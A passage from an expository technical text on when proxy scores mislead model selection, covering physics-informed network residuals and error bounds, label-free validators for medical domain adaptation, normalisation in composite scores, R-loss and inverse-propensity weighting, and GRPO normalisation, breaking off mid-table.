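The product $\|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\|$ is the condition number, which is 100 here. A problem is well conditioned if this number is close to 1 and ill conditioned if it is large. If one candidate's residual is smaller than another's by more than this factor, its error must be smaller too. The residuals in the table differ by only a factor of 5, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Multiplying the second equation by 100 would make residual and error equal, but finding the right weight for an equation requires knowing something about the inverse.

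### Networks trained to satisfy a differential equation

A physics-informed neural network takes a point in space or time as input and returns an approximate solution there. Training evaluates the residual of the differential equation at a finite set of points and adjusts the network to reduce it. The inverse of the differential operator takes the place of $A^{-1}$, so conditioning still matters. A new difficulty is that the residual between the sampled points may be quite different from the residual at them.

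In *ASTRAL*, Fanaskov, Yu and colleagues (2024) use a simple equation to show that residual and error can disagree in either direction. The equation is $\phi''(x) = 0$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, with $\phi = 0$ at both ends, and its only solution is $\phi = 0$. One wrong answer is the wave $\epsilon\sin(x/\epsilon)$, which never exceeds $\epsilon$ but has a second derivative as large as $1/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1/(100\pi)$, the wave stays within about 0.003 of the solution, but its residual reaches 314.

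Another wrong answer is a tent, which rises in a straight line from zero at $x = -1$ to a height $\alpha$ at $x = 0$ and falls in a straight line back to zero at $x = 1$. The second derivative of a straight line is zero, so the residual is zero everywhere except at the peak, where it is undefined. The training loss is zero even if $\alpha$ is a million, unless one of the sampled points is $x = 0$. A smooth network can't produce a perfectly sharp peak, but it can round the peak off between two sampled points.

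Checking the residual at more points does not necessarily help. In *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) take the equation $f(x) = 0$ on the interval from 0 to 1, where the residual is the error itself and conditioning plays no role. Their candidate is zero at $n+1$ evenly spaced points and rises to 1 almost immediately on either side of each. With $n = 10$, the residual is zero at all eleven points, but the candidate's average is at least 0.98. As $n$ grows, the average gets closer to 1. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that, in this kind of training, one can alter the solution between the sampled points without changing the loss.

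Because trained networks may rarely look like tents or combs, Fanaskov and colleagues trained ordinary physics-informed networks on 100 diffusion equations with known solutions. Within each solution, they compared where the residual was large with where the error was large, and found an average correlation of only 0.22. This doesn't measure how often selecting among several networks by their residuals would give the wrong one.

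### Error bounds that can be computed

If we know enough about the equation, we can turn the residual into a guaranteed limit on the error. For an equation of the form $\dot{x} = f(t, x)$, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, use the bound

$$|e(t)| \le e^{Lt}|e(0)| + \int_0^t e^{L(t-s)}|r(s)|\,ds$$

where $e$ is the error, $r$ the residual and $L$ the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which $f$ can change as $x$ changes. The exponentials allow for early errors growing over time.

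Such a bound can be very loose. One of their test problems is $\dot{x} = -2x$, for which $L = 2$. Suppose a network starts at the correct value and its residual never exceeds 0.001. At $t = 5$ the bound is about 11. But this equation shrinks errors, and a version of the bound for linear equations that uses this fact gives 0.0005. The bound may also fail if $L$ is wrong. Hillebrecht and Unger estimate $L$ at the sampled points, and warn that too few points can make the estimate too low. *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) uses the identity from the matrix example, that the error equals the inverse operator applied to the residual. Its bounds hold for any network, even an untrained one, but only for certain classes of equation, mostly linear.

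Fanaskov and colleagues use a different kind of bound, and train the network to minimise it. Take the equation $-(a\phi')' = f$ with $\phi = 0$ at both ends, and a candidate $\tilde\phi$ that satisfies these end conditions. For any sufficiently smooth function $y$,

$$\big\|\sqrt{a}\,(\phi' - \tilde\phi')\big\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\,\|f + y'\| \;+\; \Big\|\frac{y - a\tilde\phi'}{\sqrt{a}}\Big\|$$

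The left side is the error in the energy norm, which compares slopes instead of values. The right side does not depend on the unknown solution. In it, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the equation's operator, so the first factor is large when the problem is ill-conditioned. A second network supplies $y$, an estimate of the flux $a\phi'$ (the flow of heat, for example).

To derive the bound, write the squared error as an integral involving $w = \phi - \tilde\phi$. Integration by parts shows that $\int (w'y + wy')\,dx = 0$, so we can add this for free and obtain

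$$\int a\,(w')^2\,dx = \int w\,(f + y')\,dx + \int w'\,(y - a\tilde\phi')\,dx$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each integral on the right is at most the error times one term of the bound. Dividing by the error gives the result.

The tent can't get a good score under this bound. With $a = 1$ and $f = 0$, setting $y = 0$ gives $\alpha\sqrt{2}$, which is exactly the tent's error in the energy norm. A $y$ that followed the tent's slope would reduce the second term, but it would have to fall by $2\alpha$ around the peak, which would make the first term large. The rapid wave's values are almost right, but its slopes are wrong by up to 1 and its error in the energy norm is 1. The bound is therefore far too pessimistic for someone who only cares about the values.

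In the 100 diffusion problems, the part of the bound that compares slope and flux had a correlation of 0.82 with the location of the error. The average bound was about twice the average error for a convection-diffusion equation and about eleven times the average error for one form of Maxwell's equations. Training on the bound was usually about as accurate as training on the residual. It was much more accurate on that form of Maxwell's equations (a relative error of 0.45% against 5.49%) and less accurate on an L-shaped domain (0.8% against 0.26%).

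Each type of equation needs its own derivation of such a bound. The bound's integrals must also be evaluated accurately, because numerical errors can push the computed bound below the true error, as Fanaskov and colleagues acknowledge. Even a correct bound may rank candidates wrongly if it is looser for some than for others. We can be certain that one candidate is better only if its upper bound lies below the other's lower bound. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) derives both upper and lower bounds.

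Other recent work deals with the residual between the sampled points. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) computes rigorous upper bounds on the residual over the whole domain and converts them into error bounds, with examples for the heat and wave equations. Mukherjee and colleagues consider candidate networks that share a bound on their steepness and agree with a known value at one point. They prove that these networks converge to the solution if the sampled residual shrinks to zero as the points fill the domain. The steepness bound rules out their counterexample, whose sides get steeper as $n$ grows. The proof only covers convergence in the limit, so for a particular network they also need to bound the residual everywhere.

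Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, applied guaranteed bounds to ordinary programs as well as networks. The task was to compute the electric field around an electrode in heart tissue and the resulting impedance, about 93.95 ohms. The checker needs a voltage field with exactly the right values at the electrode and ground, and a current field that conserves charge exactly. The energy of the voltage field gives a lower bound on the impedance, and the energy of the current field gives an upper bound. If a solver returns only a voltage, a helper program computes a current for it, which takes about as much work as solving the problem again.

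Dovelos put five one-line bugs into a correct solver. All five versions passed the usual test, which checks whether the answers converge as the calculation is repeated on finer grids, but they converged to the solution of the wrong problem. A version with the conductivities of tissue and blood swapped gave 136.7 ohms, well outside its bounds of 88.62 to 93.98. A version that insulated a boundary instead of grounding it was only 0.2% off, and the check on boundary values caught it.

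A guaranteed interval can also be too wide to be useful. One program written by a language model left the voltage at zero everywhere away from the boundary and reported an impedance of about 0.00006 ohms. Its interval ran from 0.00006 to 93.98 ohms, which included both the correct impedance and the program's wrong one. For neural networks that combined a fixed set of solution shapes, the intervals were at most 0.0021% wide within the range of the training data and 0.3% to 25% wide outside it. For networks that could output any value at each grid point, the intervals were valid but too wide to use. The guarantees also apply only to the equation as specified, and do not cover whether it describes a real heart.

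### What label-free scores measure

A hospital that must choose a diagnostic model for unlabelled patients may have labelled images from another hospital (the source) and unlabelled images of its own (the target). Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a classifier on both, often by making the network's internal features look alike in the two populations. Training produces many checkpoints, or snapshots of the model at different stages, and the hospital needs a validator, a score that ranks them without target labels. There is no equation that the right answer must satisfy, so the hospital has no inverse operator to convert the score into an error.

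| Validator | What gives a good score | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Correct answers on source images | Any difference between source and target |
| DEV and DEV-N | Low loss on source images, with more weight on those most like the target | Changes in which features go with which diagnosis |
| Entropy | Confident predictions on target images | Whether the confident predictions are right |
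| BNM | Confident predictions spread over the classes | Whether the right patients are in each class |
| SND | Target images with many close neighbours in the feature space | Whether neighbours share a diagnosis |
| ClassAMI | Predictions that match natural clusters of target images | Whether the clusters match diagnoses |
| Feature alignment | The same distribution of features in both populations | Which patients are matched with which |

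Entropy is $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. A prediction of 99% against 1% has an entropy of 0.06, and one of 60% against 40% has 0.67. A model that predicts with high confidence that every patient is healthy therefore has low entropy and gets an excellent score.

Combining these scores doesn't necessarily help. In the earlier example, the classifier could be right or wrong about every patient in a new hospital. If half the patients in each hospital are ill and the new scanner reverses the contrast, the classifier can have perfect source accuracy, confident and evenly spread predictions, and identical feature distributions in the two hospitals, yet misdiagnose every patient in the new one.

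*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) is an early large comparison, which used one million checkpoints from ten adaptation algorithms on 31 tasks with digits and everyday images. At the time, most papers on adaptation algorithms chose their checkpoints with the target labels, which a real user wouldn't have. Plain source accuracy had the best average performance for six of the ten algorithms and on two of the four groups of tasks. On the other two groups it did badly, and BNM was best. SND was consistently the worst.

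Musgrave and colleagues gave extra weight to the top of the ranking, because only the highest-scoring checkpoint gets used. On one task, entropy's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.845 without this weighting but 0.247 with it, because checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% had almost the same entropy score.

### Eleven medical-imaging scenarios

In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (August 2026) tested the choice a hospital would face, including which algorithm to use. They built five scenarios from brain scans (Alzheimer's disease or normal), four from chest X-rays (pneumonia or not) and two from retinal images (glaucoma or not). In the brain and chest scenarios, they moved a model between datasets from different hospitals, scanners or patient groups. In the retinal scenarios, they moved it between two imaging techniques used on the same patients.

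The researchers ran ten adaptation algorithms, though not all of them in every scenario. They trained each algorithm at three adaptation strengths and saved checkpoints at 50 stages of training, which gave 150 checkpoints per scenario. Including repetitions, they ranked over 80,000 checkpoints with 13 validators. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on ill patients and the accuracy on healthy ones, so a model that gives everyone the same diagnosis gets 50%.

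There was usually a good model to choose. The best checkpoint in each scenario averaged 84.5%, close to the 87.5% of models trained on labelled target images. The table compares this average with those from other ways of choosing a checkpoint. The DEV-N and entropy rows each show the average from using that validator in all eleven scenarios.

| How the checkpoint is chosen | Mean balanced accuracy (%) |
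|---|---|
| All target labels (best available) | 84.5 |
| Accuracy on 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the other images | 79.5 |
| Best validator for each scenario, identified with target labels | 78.2 |
| No single choice: average of the predictions of all validators' picks | 78.0 |
| Accuracy on 5 labelled brain scans, or 1% of the other images | 74.8 |
| DEV-N in every scenario | 74.2 |
| Entropy in every scenario | 54.1 |

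The 78.2% figure is too favourable to the validators, since a hospital couldn't know in advance which one would work best. Of the 13 validators, DEV-N did best when used in every scenario. In four of the eleven scenarios, entropy selected a checkpoint with a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, the score of a model that puts everyone in one class.

Poor selection also wasted most of the benefit of adaptation. Allowing adapted models raised the average accuracy from 79.9% to 84.5% with selection by target labels, but only from 73.4% to 74.2% with selection by DEV-N.

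To find out why, Xiong and colleagues computed rank correlations between scores and true accuracy. Within one algorithm, the validators were moderately informative on average, but a validator that ranked one algorithm's checkpoints well could rank another's in the wrong order. In the shift from one retinal technique to the other, BNM had a correlation of 0.88 for one algorithm's checkpoints and −0.42 for another's. Across algorithms, most correlations were weak or negative, and many validators tended to score worse checkpoints higher. In one brain scenario, the loss on source data had a correlation of 0.57 within an algorithm and −0.04 across all of them.

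A likely explanation is that each algorithm shifts the score by its own amount. Some algorithms train the network to make confident and varied predictions, which several validators score highly. The BNM validator uses the same formula as the BNM algorithm's training loss. Such a shift is the same for all of an algorithm's checkpoints, so it cancels when we compare them with each other, but it is a candidate-specific bias when we compare them with another algorithm's checkpoints.

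Part of the drop in correlation comes from measuring it on different sets of checkpoints. Within an algorithm they used all the checkpoints, but across algorithms they used only the ten that the validator scored highest in each. Restricting the range of scores like this weakens a correlation even when the validator is reasonably good. The accuracy figures don't have this problem because they used the validator to select from the full pool.

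The best available accuracy is probably somewhat inflated too. The best checkpoint was chosen on the same images used to measure its accuracy, and the brain scenarios had only about 100 such images. With over a thousand checkpoints, some will do well by luck. But the chest datasets have thousands of images, and in one of those scenarios the best validator was still 10.6 points below the best available accuracy. Repeating that scenario with three other network architectures gave gaps of 6.1 to 8.3 points.

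Averaging the predictions of all the selected checkpoints needs no labels and worked about as well as knowing the best validator in advance. In one chest scenario, though, it reached only 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best validator and 77.1% for choosing with 1% of the labels.

### Six chest X-ray models

Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in a study from the same month, *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*. They ranked six existing image models by how well each would detect pneumonia in the PadChest dataset. The labelled images came from three other datasets, one at a time.

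Their score divides the target images into groups according to the model's predicted probability of pneumonia. For each group, one small classifier learns to separate the group's images, all labelled healthy, from images of source patients known to be ill. A second classifier learns to separate the same images, now all labelled ill, from images of healthy source patients. Both are then tested on further labelled source images. If everyone in the group is healthy, the first classifier does well and the second badly, but if the group is mixed, they perform about equally. A model gets a high score when each of its groups is almost entirely healthy or almost entirely ill.

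When each image model had a small classifier on top, trained on source labels, the ranking's correlation with the true ranking was 0.943 for all three sources. When the models classified images from text descriptions alone, the correlation was between 0.714 and 0.943.

With six models, 0.943 means exactly one pair of neighbours is in the wrong order. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders do at least this well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But ranking the models by their performance on held-out source images gave 1.000, 0.829 and 0.943 with the trained classifiers, and 0.943, 1.000 and 0.886 without. With ten groups, the new score did better in two of these six comparisons, worse in three and the same in one.

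It did better when there were few held-out source images. With 50 of them, its average correlation was 0.683 against 0.605 for one source and 0.880 against 0.706 for another. But Larrea and colleagues kept all the labelled training images, so the result doesn't show what would happen at a hospital with few labels overall. They also adjusted the share of ill patients in the target data to match the source, which requires target labels. They describe this as an experimental control that the method doesn't need.

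The two studies set very different tasks.

| | Xiong and colleagues | Larrea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Over 1,000 checkpoints per scenario | Six models |
| Did training use the target images? | Yes | No |
| Shifts | Eleven, over three kinds of imaging | Three sources, one target |
| Label-free scores | 13 | One |
| Main measure | Accuracy of the selected checkpoint | Rank correlation |

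Six separately developed models are easier to rank than a thousand checkpoints, many of them nearly identical. One of the six, a general-purpose model with no medical training, came last for every source, and the pairs that the score ranked in the wrong order had similar accuracy. None of the six had trained on the target images, so training could not have made their scores on those images misleadingly good. The three results share the same models and target, so they are closer to one test repeated with different source data than to three separate tests. Xiong and colleagues did not include this score among their 13, and nobody has yet shown whether it would reliably rank a large pool of adapted checkpoints.

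## Weights and normalisation: how they decide which candidate wins

When no single score captures the whole error, people often combine several in a composite proxy:

$$\hat{E}(c) = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{t_k(c) - m_k}{s_k}$$

Here $t_k(c)$ is the candidate's error on term $k$, $w_k$ is the weight, and $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the numbers that shift and rescale the term. The scores of two candidates then differ by

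$$\hat{E}(c) - \hat{E}(c') = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{s_k}\,\big(t_k(c) - t_k(c')\big)$$

The shift cancels when candidates are compared, so the weight and the scale matter only through their ratio. Halving a term's scale has the same effect as doubling its weight, so a careless choice of scale can undo the intended weighting.

### Stated weights and effective weights

A term can influence the choice only if the candidates differ on it. Its effective weight is $w_k/s_k$ times its spread across the candidates. Suppose two terms both have $w_k/s_k = 1$, and the first ranges from 0.90 to 0.92 while the second ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Their effective weights are 0.02 and 0.8, so the second counts forty times as much. A candidate with the lowest first error, 0.90, loses to one with the highest, 0.92, if its second error is more than 0.02 higher.

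Correlation between terms also affects how closely each one tracks the total. Suppose three terms have equal weights and equal spread, the first two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the third is uncorrelated with both. Because the first two are nearly the same measurement counted twice, each has a squared correlation of 0.75 with the total, compared with 0.21 for the third.

Paruolo (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined five published composites, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. A variable's stated importance often differed greatly from its actual influence. Because of correlations among the variables, often no set of non-negative weights could achieve the stated importance.

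Terms need not all have the same spread. If candidates range from 0.90 to 0.92 on a term because they are about equally good on it, that term should have little influence. Rescaling the range to run from 0 to 1 would also magnify the noise, so repeated runs of one candidate that typically differ by 0.01 would then differ by 0.5. A term's influence on the whole ranking also doesn't show how much it affects the winner, because most of its spread may come from candidates that nobody would choose.

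### Scales that depend on the other candidates

For each error term, min-max scaling subtracts the smallest error in the pool and divides by the range, so the best candidate gets 0 and the worst gets 1. Benchmarks often use it, including one for methods that merge single-cell data. But the scale depends on which candidates are in the pool.

Suppose candidate A has errors (1, 5), B has (3, 2) and D has (5, 6). Both terms have a range of 4. With equal weights, A scores 0 + 0.75 = 0.75, B scores 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and D scores 2, so B wins. Now add C, with errors (3, 22), which is no better than B on the first term and far worse than all the others on the second. The range of the second term rises to 20. A's score falls to 0.15 and B's stays at 0.5, so A wins, although the errors of A and B have not changed.

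Candidate A is better than B by 2 on the first error and worse by 3 on the second, so B should win if one unit of the second error matters more than two thirds as much as one unit of the first. Any scaling of the errors sets this relative weight, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

| Scaling | Rate among A, B and D | Winner | Rate with C added | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one unit for one unit | 1 | B | 1 | B |
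| Min-max | 1 | B | 0.20 | A |
| Standard deviation | 0.96 | B | 0.18 | A |
| Ranks | varies | A and B tie | varies | A |

Dividing by the standard deviation is usually less sensitive to a single extreme candidate in a large pool, but in a small pool it fails in the same way. Ranks limit the effect of an extreme value, since C would have the same rank if its second error were 22,000. They still depend on the pool, because each new candidate that falls between A and B on a term widens the gap between their ranks. They also discard the size of the differences, so a trivial lead can count as much as a large one.

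A fixed scale is the easiest to defend, if someone chose it before seeing the candidates and can explain what it means. It might be the smallest difference that matters in practice, or the gap between a standard method and a perfect score. With a fixed scale, adding a losing candidate can't change the winner. Ranks are reasonable when the terms have no meaningful units. Scaling by the spread of the candidate pool is harder to justify, except as a rough first look. Anyone who uses it can at least remove the worst candidates one at a time and check whether the winner changes.

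### Dividing by the outcome

Forecasters often divide each absolute error by the observed value so that they can average over large and small quantities. This mean percentage error favours low forecasts. If the outcome is equally likely to be 50 or 150, a forecast of 50 has an average error of 33%, while a forecast of 100, the mean outcome, has an average error of 67%.

| Forecast | Percentage error if 50 | Percentage error if 150 | Mean percentage error | Mean absolute error |
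|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 50 |
| 100 | 100% | 33% | 67% | 50 |
| 150 | 200% | 0% | 100% | 50 |

Percentage error can strongly favour the lowest of several forecasts even when all have the same mean absolute error. An error of 50 counts as 100% when the outcome is 50 but only 33% when it is 150, so errors on low outcomes carry more weight. For quantities that can't be negative, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by more. A search for the forecasting model with the smallest percentage error will therefore tend to select one that predicts too little.

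Percentage error is defensible if a miss of a given size does less harm when the outcome is larger. If we only want to combine products that sell in different quantities, we can divide each product's errors by a fixed figure, such as its average sales in an earlier period. If forecasting twice the outcome is as bad as forecasting half of it, we can use the absolute difference between the logarithms of forecast and outcome. In the example, this gives 0.55 for all three forecasts.

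### Whose errors count in the R-loss

Weights can also apply to people instead of error terms. The R-loss, one of the criteria for choosing a treatment-effect model, contains such weights although its formula doesn't show them. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, built it from an older identity. Let $m(x)$ be the average outcome of patients with characteristics $x$, whatever treatment they received, and $e(x)$ the probability that they received the drug. As before, $A$ is 1 for a treated patient and 0 otherwise. If the records include every common cause of treatment and outcome, then

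$$Y - m(X) = (A - e(X))\,\tau(X) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ averages to zero for any given characteristics and treatment. The R-loss puts a candidate's estimate in place of the true effect and squares what is left over:

$$L(c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - m(X) - (A - e(X))\,\hat{\tau}_c(X)\big)^2\Big]$$

Substituting the identity turns the expression inside the square into $(A - e)(\tau - \hat{\tau}_c) + \varepsilon$. The cross-term vanishes on average because $\varepsilon$ does. Among patients with the same characteristics, the average of $(A - e)^2$ is the variance of a yes-or-no variable, $e(1-e)$. Therefore

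$$L(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[e(X)(1 - e(X))\,(\hat{\tau}_c(X) - \tau(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]$$

The last term is the same for every candidate. The first term is PEHE with a weight for each patient. The weight is 0.25 for a patient who had a 50% chance of treatment and 0.0475 for one who had a 5% chance.

The weights in the R-loss can change which model wins. Suppose half the patients had a 50% chance of treatment and half had a 5% chance. Model A has squared errors of 1 in the first group and 4 in the second, and model B has 2 and 1. Their PEHE values are 2.5 and 1.5, so B is better by that measure. Without its constant, the R-loss is 0.22 for A and 0.27 for B, so minimising the R-loss selects A.

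Mahajan and colleagues used PEHE as the measure of success in their comparison, and the R-loss often selected poor models. The difference in weights may explain part of that result. That difference can't matter when everyone has the same chance of treatment, as in many randomised trials. *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025) notes that fitting a model with the R-loss is then equivalent to fitting one with the doubly robust pseudo-outcome.

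Morzywołek, Decruyenaere and Vansteelandt (2023), in *On Weighted Orthogonal Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, give a clinical argument for the weights. They wanted to help intensive care doctors decide when to start dialysis-type treatment for patients with acute kidney injury, but doctors would never consider it for many of these patients. The weights give more influence to patients for whom the decision was uncertain, which is also where doctors most need advice. Morzywołek and colleagues also prove that weighting leaves the best function unchanged if the true effect function is among the candidates and depends on the same characteristics used to adjust for non-random treatment. But the candidates in a search are usually all imperfect, and then the weights can affect which one wins.

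There is also a statistical argument for the R-loss's weights, $e(1-e)$. If the auxiliary models are correct and outcomes have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both arms, the doubly robust pseudo-outcome has variance $\sigma^2/(e(1-e))$, which is $4\sigma^2$ at a 50% chance of treatment and about $21\sigma^2$ at 5%. The R-loss gives little weight to the patients about whom the records contain little information. Dividing by $e(1-e)$ would recover PEHE but also restore the noise.

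Neither argument helps a hospital that plans to extend a drug to patients who have rarely received it. The R-loss gives the least weight to errors in the estimated effects for those patients, which are the errors that matter most to the hospital.

### Policies that avoid the records

Inverse propensity scoring also weights past cases, this time to estimate how a new decision policy would have performed. A shop's records might contain, for each visitor $i$, the visitor's characteristics $x_i$, the offer $a_i$ that the old policy made, its probability $p_i$ of making that offer, and the resulting loss $\ell_i$. For a new policy that would make the same offer with probability $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$, the estimated loss is

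$$\hat{E}_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\,\ell_i, \qquad u_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

If the old policy made an offer 10% of the time and the new one would always make it, each record of that offer gets a weight of 10 because it stands for ten visitors. If the old policy had some chance of making each offer that the new one might make, the estimate is right on average for any policy fixed in advance.

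A search for the lowest estimated loss can favour a policy because it disagrees with the recorded choices, even if its own choices are no better. Suppose the old policy chose between two offers by coin toss, and every visitor causes a loss of 1 regardless of the offer. Every policy then has a true loss of 1. Now take four recorded visitors. Each record gets a weight of 2 if the new policy would have made the same offer, and 0 otherwise. A policy that agrees with one record has an estimated loss of 2/4 = 0.5, and one that agrees with all four has an estimated loss of 2. A policy that agrees with none has an estimated loss of 0, so the search would select it.

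Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015), call this propensity overfitting. They point out that subtracting a constant from every loss doesn't cure it. If all the losses become negative, the search favours policies that choose the recorded actions as often as possible. In one of their examples, every loss is −1 or −2, but with 100 actions and a sample in which no input repeats, a policy that copies the recorded actions has an estimated loss of −100 or lower.

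The weights should average 1, so a policy whose weights average 0.5 or 2 has a suspect estimate. Self-normalisation builds this into the score by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat{E}_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i u_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

The estimate is now a weighted average of observed losses, so it can't fall outside their range. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to every policy's score. In the shop example, the policy that agrees with one record and the policy that agrees with all four both get the correct value of 1. The policy that agrees with none has no estimate, because the records contain no evidence about it. Normalisation introduces some bias, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, but the bias shrinks to zero as the number of records grows.

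To test the correction, Swaminathan and Joachims took classification data with known labels, simulated an old policy, and gave the learning methods only the losses of the labels that policy had chosen. Both methods also penalised policies whose estimates were highly variable. The table shows the results for a data set with 22 possible labels, where the old policy got 3.44 labels wrong per item.

| Score | Losses shifted to be | Average weight of selected policy | Labels wrong per item on test data |
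|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | Positive | 0.000 | 17.31 |
| Inverse propensity | Negative | 2.802 | 2.15 |
| Self-normalised | Positive | 0.941 | 2.08 |
| Self-normalised | Negative | 0.938 | 2.07 |

Shifting the losses does not change which policy is truly best, but when the losses were positive, the ordinary score selected a policy worse than random guessing. The self-normalised score gave almost the same result with and without the shift.

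A search can still exploit the self-normalised score by choosing a policy that matches only the few records that happened to have low losses. Without the penalty on variability, the method got 3.61 labels wrong per item, slightly worse than the old policy. The correction also needs an old policy that tried every relevant action. Otherwise, as *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) shows for reward maximisation, a policy can shift probability to untried actions, which shrinks the sum of the weights and raises the estimated reward without any evidence that those actions are good.

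An alternative is to subtract a baseline $\beta$ from each loss before weighting and add it back afterwards:

$$\hat{E}_{\beta}(\pi) = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i\,(\ell_i - \beta)$$

With $\beta = 1$, every policy in the shop gets the correct estimate, including the one that agrees with no record. Jeunen (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proves that in large samples self-normalisation behaves like a baseline equal to the policy's true value, which is usually not the best choice. The baseline with the lowest variance is the covariance of $u_i$ and $u_i\ell_i$ divided by the variance of $u_i$. With enough records, the estimate using this baseline has a mean squared error no higher than that of self-normalisation. Estimating the baseline from the same records introduces a small bias, of the same order as that of self-normalisation,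 but estimating it from separate records avoids this.

Either version is easier to defend than the raw score, because the zero point of the loss is arbitrary and shouldn't determine which policy wins. Jeunen still considers self-normalisation a stable default for small samples. Neither version makes an extensive search safe. *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (Saito and Nomura, 2024) shows that even an unbiased estimate can lead a search to policies that perform much worse than estimated.

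### Balancing the terms of a differential equation

A network trained to solve a differential equation must satisfy the equation inside a region and match known values on its boundary. The loss combines the two squared residuals:

$$L = \lambda L_I + (1 - \lambda) L_B$$

where $L_I$ is the total over the interior and $L_B$ the total over the boundary. Multiplying the equation by 10 leaves its solution unchanged but multiplies $L_I$ by 100, so even $\lambda = 0.5$ isn't a neutral choice.

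In *Optimally weighted loss functions for solving PDEs with Neural Networks*, van der Meer, Oosterlee and Borovykh (2020) derive a weight by supposing that the network's answer and its derivatives are all wrong by the same small fraction $\epsilon$. The two parts of the loss are then at most $\epsilon^2 M_I$ and $\epsilon^2 M_B$, where $M_I$ depends on the size of the terms in the equation and $M_B$ on the size of those in the boundary condition. They choose the weight $\lambda$ so that $\lambda M_I = (1-\lambda)M_B$. With this choice, multiplying the equation by a constant no longer changes the balance between the two parts.

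One test used Laplace's equation, which describes steady heat flow, on a unit square. The solutions were waves of frequency $\omega$ that fade towards one side. Here $M_I$ is about $\omega^3$ and $M_B$ is about one half. At $\omega = 10\pi$, an error of 1% in everything could make the interior part of the loss as large as 3.1, but the boundary part at most 0.00005. The usual loss, which adds the average squared residuals, is equivalent to $\lambda = 0.8$, while the derived weight is $\lambda = 0.000016$.

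| Weighting at $\omega = 10\pi$ | Relative error, small network | Relative error, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 244% | 96% |
| Derived weight | 1.5% | 0.10% |
| Each part divided by its own estimated size | 0.7% | 0.10% |

With the usual loss, the small network satisfied the equation almost perfectly but missed the boundary values. Its interior residual was much smaller than those of the accurate solutions. Training a larger network for longer didn't fix this.

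$M_I$ and $M_B$ depend on the unknown solution. One could estimate them from the network's current answer, but the candidate can then influence its own scale. Van der Meer and colleagues show that using these estimates in the derived formula gives a perfect score to the answer that is zero everywhere. That answer satisfies Laplace's equation, and its derivatives are zero, so the estimated weight on the boundary error is zero.

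The third row of the table comes from a safer version, $L_I/M_I + L_B/M_B$. It doesn't have this flaw, but it can favour answers with large derivatives, because these make the denominator large. If the residual is 1 and the terms of the equation have a total size of 2, the squared ratio is 0.25. If the residual is 2 and the total size is 10, the squared ratio is 0.04, even though the residual is twice as large. The method did well in these tests, but it needed more sample points because it tended to overfit.

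Other methods adjust the weights throughout training. Chen, Howard and Stinis (2024), in *Self-adaptive weights based on balanced residual decay rate for physics-informed neural networks*, give more weight to points where the residual is shrinking slowly, while keeping the average weight at 1. On an equation whose solution oscillates faster and faster across the interval, this weighting reduced the relative error from 127% to 1.1%.

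Such weights are defensible for training, since checks against the known solution confirmed that they helped. But they are a poor basis for comparing finished networks, because two runs can end with different weights, and their losses then measure different things. The comparison needs one fixed set of weights, preferably derived from the error bounds for that equation.

### Answer length and question difficulty in GRPO

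Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that many developers have used to train language models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a checker gives each answer a reward $R_i$, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage

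$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the group of answers to that question. The original method also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, the word fragments the model produces. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation and dividing by length both distort the goal of raising the average reward.

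Dividing by length penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. With an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Short correct answers are also rewarded more per token than long ones. When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with GRPO, the answers grew steadily longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the length division may have caused some of this growth, which many people took as a sign of developing reasoning ability.

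Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weight of each question. Suppose the model writes eight answers per question.

| Answers in the group | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Total size of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
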